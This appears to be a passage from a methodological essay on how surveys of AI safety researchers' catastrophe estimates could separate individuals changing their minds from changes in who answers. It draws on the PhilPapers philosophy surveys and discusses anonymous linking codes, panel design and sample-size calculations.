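| Group | Tournament, 2022 | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| AI experts | 12% | 5% |

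On these figures, the experts' estimate more than halved during four years in which AI improved enormously. This is far more likely to be because the institute asked different experts than because experts changed their minds. Many of the tournament's specialists had ties to effective altruism, while LEAP recruited economists, think-tank staff and industry scientists as well as computer scientists. The estimate from superforecasters, who qualified in much the same way both times, hardly changed.

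Even that stability isn't evidence about individuals unless the same superforecasters took part in both projects. If they did, the institute could easily match their forecasts. Ezra Karger, who worked on both, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he wanted forecasts researchers could follow over time to see how beliefs about risk change. Nobody seems to have asked the tournament's 169 participants its risk questions again.

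### An hour at Harvard

The Harvard audience that Nate Soares addressed in March 2026 is the one group whose estimates of catastrophe clearly rose. Kestin and Soares collected estimates before and at the end of the event, which consisted of a 13-minute talk, a moderated conversation and audience questions. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose by only about 6 points. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same band, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

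| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Rose | Fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who had heard less beforehand changed their estimates more. The ten self-described experts were the closest group at the event to the existing safety community. Two of them lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are far too few to show that the event reassured experts, but the result fits the institute's debates, in which people who already knew the arguments mostly kept their estimates.

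The size of the change among newcomers is harder to trust. They had just heard Soares, the president of MIRI, who also co-wrote the study, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kestin, who moderated, did raise counterarguments, and the poll was anonymous, but some newcomers may still have felt that a higher answer was expected. Nobody knows what they would have answered a month later.

Drop-out was a problem even here. Of the 129 people who answered before the talk, 40 (31%) didn't answer afterwards. Some probably left for unrelated reasons, but if people unimpressed by the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second poll, the measured rise in the average is too large. In the worst case, where all 40 had lowered their estimates by 15 points, the average change among the 129 would have been close to zero.

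### What people remember

The August 2020 survey of safety researchers questioned people only once, asking them to compare their current view of one risk scenario with the view they held in their first year in AI safety or governance. It found that 69% said they had lowered the scenario's probability, which is about 52 people if all 75 respondents answered.

The scenario was "Superintelligence", named after the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world. This finding reflects a change in the field's thinking, but it isn't evidence that most safety researchers had become less worried about AI.

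A researcher can truthfully report having lowered the probability of the "Superintelligence" scenario even though their estimate of the total risk has risen. Suppose that in 2014 a researcher put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20%, with "Superintelligence" accounting for 16 percentage points of that. By 2020 they put the total at 30%, but the scenario accounts for only 6 points.

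Something like this probably happened to many of them. Almost all the alternatives in the survey became prominent only in the four years or so before it, so people who joined earlier had few other scenarios to assign probability to. The organisers suggested that respondents might have come to think other disasters would happen first, without finding Bostrom's account less plausible. By 2020 the median respondent thought that, if a catastrophe occurred, there was a 50% chance it would be one of the survey's three scenarios about misaligned AI, including "Superintelligence".

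Memory is another source of error, because people often reconstruct an old opinion from their current one and a story about how they got there. Among safety researchers in 2020 the familiar story was that the field had started with Bostrom and grown more sophisticated, so a respondent might remember believing in his scenario more firmly than they really did. The question also recorded only the direction of the change, so somebody who went from 30% to 29% counts the same as somebody who went from 80% to 5%.

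Recalled estimates also exclude everyone who had left the field by 2020. The interval varied among respondents, since "the first year" might have been 2005 for one and 2019 for another.

### Public revisions by individuals

Dated public estimates don't depend on memory. The clearest example comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on AI systems that seek power. In April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The event and deadline were the same, so he clearly updated, and his estimate at least doubled. But this is only one person, and his second estimate gives only a lower bound.

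It is harder to tell whether Christiano's estimates have changed. In April 2023, more than three years before the warning about loss of control that Chivers reported, he published estimates of 22% for an AI takeover and 46% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The 2026 warning has no number, and it concerns the next few years instead of the decade after powerful AI is built. He could have said the same thing if he had kept his 22% but come to think that powerful AI was about to arrive.

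In the 2023 post, Christiano also warned that his figures varied from day to day. He might say 50% one day and 33% another, usually without having learned anything new. A 17-point difference between two quotations is therefore weak evidence that a researcher's view has changed, even if the researcher has thought about the question for a decade. Amodei's figures look steadier. In 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, and the 25% he gave Axios in 2025 is at the top of that range.

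Even a complete collection of public revisions would be a biased sample of the changes people make. Suppose that, of 200 researchers, 40 raise their estimates by ten points in a year, 40 lower theirs by ten points and 120 don't change theirs. The average stays the same. But if a quarter of those who became more worried say so in public, and only one in 20 of those who became less worried do, the record will contain ten upward revisions and two downward ones. Counting them would give the false impression that the field was becoming much more alarmed.

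The real imbalance between increases and decreases could be greater or smaller, but increases are more likely to be reported. A researcher who becomes frightened has a reason to warn people, whereas one who becomes calmer can just get on with their work. After Coxon's resignation, journalists also wanted to know which experts agreed with him, so they were more interested in a frightened researcher than in one whose estimate had fallen from 15% to 10%. People rarely announce small changes, which makes the typical revision look bigger than it is.

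The bias can reverse when fashions change. In a year when AI progress seemed to be stalling, a prominent pessimist who recanted would make a better story than a colleague who had grown more anxious, and the public record would probably suggest that the field was becoming less worried.

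## Survey designs that could tell updating from turnover

David Bourget and David Chalmers have run the kind of survey that AI safety lacks, but on their fellow philosophers. In 2009 they put 30 questions to philosophers at 99 departments, and 931 people answered. In 2020 they repeated the questions and invited a much wider group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 answered. In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), they warn against comparing the two headline results directly.

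| Whose answers | Theists in 2009 | Theists in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 14.6% | 18.8% |
| Comparable departments | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| People who answered both times | 10.1% | 10.7% |

In the first row, theism is about four points higher in 2020 than in 2009, but the 2020 survey included many departments that the 2009 survey had left out, and philosophers in those departments are more likely to believe in God. Theism fell slightly among the 648 respondents from 100 departments chosen in much the same way as in 2009, and it barely changed among people who answered both surveys.

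The published percentages are consistent with 337 repeat respondents, about 36% of the 2009 sample. In 2009, a smaller share of this group than of the other respondents were theists. A panel of people willing to answer twice can show how its members' views changed, but it may not be typical of the profession.

### Splitting the philosophers' answers

These percentages are enough to apply the three-part identity. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for theism, for belief in a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not depend on experience), and for the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

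| Source of the change | Theism | A priori knowledge | Divert the trolley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat respondents changed their answers | +0.6 | −2.4 | −7.4 |
| People who answered only in 2020 | +1.8 | +3.3 | −1.2 |
| People who answered only in 2009 | −4.5 | +2.8 | +6.6 |
| Total, comparable departments | −2.1 | +3.7 | −2.0 |

Two cross-sections would have suggested that philosophers increasingly accepted a priori knowledge, but acceptance fell by 2.4 points among the people who answered twice, a change that could be due to chance. The split between updating and turnover is also approximate, because some repeat respondents had moved to other departments, and many people who answered only once were presumably philosophers at both dates.

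A change to the questionnaire may explain the drop in the trolley column, which looks like the best evidence that individuals changed their minds. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers added a question about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Among respondents who chose one of the two trolley answers, 89% would divert it if they saw the trolley question first, and 78% if they saw the footbridge question first. If about half of the repeat respondents saw the footbridge question first, an effect of that size would lower their average by about six points, which matches the observed fall from 92% to 86%.

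For most comparisons, Bourget and Chalmers use swing, the change in an answer's relative strength. PhilPapers, the project that hosts the survey, defines relative strength as the answer's percentage minus the average percentage for all answers to that question. Swing is useful when "other" becomes more popular and every named view loses support. In comparable departments, for example, classical logic fell from 52% to 40% while non-classical logic rose by less than two points, a swing of 6.7 points towards non-classical logic.

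Repeat respondents also swung towards non-classical logic, by 4.8 points, so turnover can't explain the whole shift. Most of their swings were below two points, but a swing, like the stayers' term, is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Bourget and Chalmers therefore conclude too much when they take the small swings as support for the impression that philosophers seldom change their views. The share of people who changed their answer would be more informative.

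### Linking a person's answers

Bourget and Chalmers could follow individuals because they kept the answers for possible follow-up surveys, and told respondents they would. A safety researcher might not trust an organiser from another institute with a record of their P(doom). The usual alternative is a self-generated code. Respondents answer the same few personal questions in each survey, and the organiser links questionnaires whose answers match, without learning names.

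Nwankwo used five questions to link a group of students' responses across two surveys, including the day of the month they were born and the first letter of their mother's first name. Only 55% gave the same five answers both times. Accepting any three matching answers raised the linked share to 83%.

Codes sometimes link the responses of two different people. *Matching Anonymous Pre-Posttests Using Subject-Generated Information* checked the codes of 745 students against a separate system of anonymous stickers. The codes linked 75.2% of the pairs correctly, left 22.1% unmatched and linked 2.7% wrongly, so about one link in 29 was false. False links hardly affect the average change, because they only shuffle answers within the group. But they can join one researcher's estimate of 10% to another's of 80%, which would look like one person making a large update.

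Unmatched people are a greater threat to the average, since those who forget or mistype a code may differ from those who don't. *Improving the Use of Self-Generated Identification Codes* (Schnell, Bachteler and Reiher, 2010) recommends longer codes and a matching rule that tolerates small differences. Errors also build up over time. *Challenges in Assigning Panel Data With Cryptographic Self-generated Codes* (Beckord) describes a 13-wave crime study whose staff had to compare handwriting to settle doubtful cases, though Beckord still saw no alternative that protected anonymity. *Methodological Issues With Coding Participants in Anonymous Psychological Longitudinal Studies* (Audette, Hammond and Rochester, 2019) reports no consensus on the best method.

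Codes work better within small units, according to the trial protocol *Effects of the ACT OUT! Social Issue Theater Program on Social-Emotional Competence*, probably because there are fewer people to confuse. Nwankwo added each student's site and classroom to the code. An AI safety survey couldn't use employers the same way, because people change jobs. Suppose 100 researchers answered Nwankwo's questions twice, and any two of them had a 7% chance of sharing a given letter. About 20 pairs of different researchers would then agree on at least three answers. A safety survey would need more questions or a stricter matching rule, though a stricter rule would leave more people unmatched.

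### Asking when people joined and what they thought

Asking respondents what year they joined the community is easy and lets analysts exclude newcomers, but it can't remove the effect of departures. Birth years served a similar purpose in the philosophy survey. Views whose support grew more in departments than among repeat respondents were often those that younger philosophers favoured, so Bourget and Chalmers think younger staff account for much of the difference, but not all of it.

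A survey question about time spent in AI safety needs a strict definition of when that time begins, such as the start of a person's first paid job whose main purpose is to reduce severe harm from AI. Otherwise some people would count their years in other fields.

Excluding newcomers also shrinks the sample. If 64% of a survey's 59 respondents had joined the community since the previous survey, only about 21 would be left. Comparing them with the 75 respondents of August 2020 would reliably detect only changes of about 17 points or more.

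Organisers could also ask people what probability of catastrophe they would have given when they joined. This would help show whether newcomers arrived worried or became worried afterwards, but it relies on memory. Organisers could measure the recall error in a panel survey by asking members to recall their first answer and comparing it with the one recorded. If people who once said 10% and now say 30% remember having said 20%, recalled answers would show only half of the real change.

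Fellowships and courses could avoid relying on memory by asking participants for their estimates on the first day and storing the dated answers. Asking on the application form would be worse, because applicants may raise their estimates if they guess that selectors prefer worried people. First-day answers would still miss people who entered the field through an ordinary job.

### Reweighting, new members and leavers

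Reweighting to a fixed mix of institutions requires a reliable estimate of each institution's share of the field. Bourget and Chalmers had a database of almost everyone they invited, with affiliations and publications. When they reweighted the 2020 answers by gender and specialism, few results moved by more than three points. AI safety has no such database, so an analyst would have to use rough head counts like McAleese's.

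PhilPapers also compares the same 99 departments at both dates. This method wouldn't work for long in the safety community, because the Future of Humanity Institute has closed and MIRI has given up technical research. Broad types of employer last longer than individual institutes, but grouping respondents by type would obscure differences within each type.

Weighting also reduces precision. In the earlier example, the reweighted average of 50 answers is only about as precise as an unweighted average of 32.

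A refreshed panel adds new members at each wave. Some should be recent entrants to the field, so that the panel keeps up with its population. Others should be people who have long been in the field but have never been surveyed. If this second group's first answers resemble those of similar people who have answered several times, repeated questioning probably hasn't changed the panel's answers much. Without an up-to-date list of the field and a good response rate among new recruits, the refreshed part will have its own bias.

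An exit questionnaire asks people leaving the field for their current estimate, their reasons and their next job, but few would answer. If 5% of a field of 1,100 people left each year and a third of them replied, there would be about 18 answers a year, with a standard error of almost six points. The timing may also skew the answers, since someone who has just resigned in protest may give a higher figure than they gave a month earlier, and someone who has just taken a job building AI systems may give a lower one.

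Using the last answer people gave in a regular panel survey before they left the community avoids both distortions. *Predictors of intention to leave and actual turnover among midwives* describes a similar design in Sweden, which used self-generated codes to link the 2020 and 2023 answers of 478 midwives. These midwives did not differ significantly from those who answered only in 2020 in age, experience, care setting or earlier intention to leave. A safety panel could likewise compare the earlier catastrophe estimates of people who kept answering with those of people who stopped.

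The midwives' unions sent out the invitations, so a midwife who changed employers could still receive one. A survey of the AI safety community that relied on work email addresses would lose people when they left their jobs, which is when their answers would be most useful for telling updating from turnover.

### How many people a survey needs

The February 2026 answers had a standard deviation of 24.2 points. The usual formula for comparing the means of two separate samples is:

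people in each sample = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (change to detect)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. The 0.84 gives the survey 80% power, meaning it would detect a real change of the stated size four times out of five. For a five-point change, the formula gives about 370 people in each sample.

For a panel, we multiply the result by one minus the correlation between people's first and second answers. If that correlation is 0.8, we need only 74 people to answer twice.

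| Change to detect | Each of two separate samples | Panel, correlation 0.5 | Panel, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,020 | 510 | 204 |
| 5 points | 370 | 184 | 74 |
| 10 points | 92 | 46 | 18 |

Two separate samples of 59, the size of the 2026 survey, can reliably detect only a change of about 12 points or more. Most of the differences between the means of the three safety surveys are smaller than that.

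These formulas assume a large population. Random samples from a field of 1,100 people would need only about 275 people each, because each would cover a quarter of the field. But none of the three safety surveys drew a random sample.

A panel's advantage depends on the correlation between each person's answers in the two waves, which nobody seems to have measured for safety researchers. Suppose people's answers vary from day to day around a settled view, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even if nobody changed their mind, the correlation would be only about 0.62, and the panel would need 141 people instead of 74. Christiano's warning about his own figures suggests that this much variation is plausible. Asking a few dozen people the same question twice, two weeks apart, would be a cheap way to measure it.

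The panel also has to start much larger than it ends. If codes link 78% of those who answer twice, 95 people must answer twice to give 74 linked pairs. LEAP kept about two-thirds of its members between its first and eighth waves. At a similar rate, this panel would have to start with about 140 people. If half of those invited take part, the organiser has to invite about 285, roughly a quarter of the field.

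The 74 pairs would measure only updating among people who stayed. Measuring how newcomers differ from them would take a further sample of newcomers.

### Surveying people who know each other

Details that help an analyst also help a colleague identify the respondent. McAleese counted only eight people in agent foundations in 2025, so employer, specialism and year of joining could easily single out one of them. Self-generated codes offer little protection from a colleague who knows the respondent's birthday and mother's name. Free-text comments add to the risk. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed that AI agents with web search can trace some anonymised interviews with scientists to their published work. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tried this on all 1,250 interviews in the same collection and reported 43 matches, but had no record of the real identities to check them against.

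A trusted outsider could hold the individual answers and publish reweighted averages. This is a better compromise than publishing results only for groups of at least ten, a rule that would have hidden the five MIRI answers from May 2021. Without those answers, nobody outside could have adjusted that survey for MIRI's share. Respondents may find it easier to trust an outsider who doesn't work in the field.

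Colleagues also influence each other, so their answers carry less information than the same number of independent answers. Suppose 59 respondents come from ten institutions, and answers from the same institution correlate at 0.2. The survey is then about as precise as one with 30 independent respondents, and two such surveys could reliably detect only a change of 18 points or more. A panel has the same problem if colleagues change their minds together, for instance after an incident at their company. Recruiting two people from each of many institutions is therefore better than recruiting ten from each of a few.

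The hardest requirement may be to agree on a question and keep it. This was difficult even for philosophers, whose topics have hardly changed in centuries. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the common complaint that the answers they offered were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. In AI safety, the threats that worry researchers can change within a few years. At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on the risk that people use AI to seize power. A researcher who used to fear disobedient systems most, and now fears a dictator with obedient ones, would give a lower answer to the 2021 misalignment question without being any less afraid.

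A survey could keep the wording of one broad question about catastrophe fixed and always ask it first, so that newer questions can't influence the answer as the footbridge question may have done. Questions about particular threats could follow and change over time. If the main wording had to change, the organiser could ask the panel both versions in the same wave, in random order. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.8, a panel of 74 people could be enough to detect a five-point effect of wording. Splitting a sample of 59 between the two versions would detect only effects of about 18 points or more.

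A question's meaning can change between surveys even if its wording stays the same. "Before 2100" covered 74 years in 2026 and will cover 64 in 2036, so the same person's estimate should fall a little if they think part of the danger has passed. "Within the next 50 years" keeps the length constant but covers different years each time. A survey could include both versions by adding one question.
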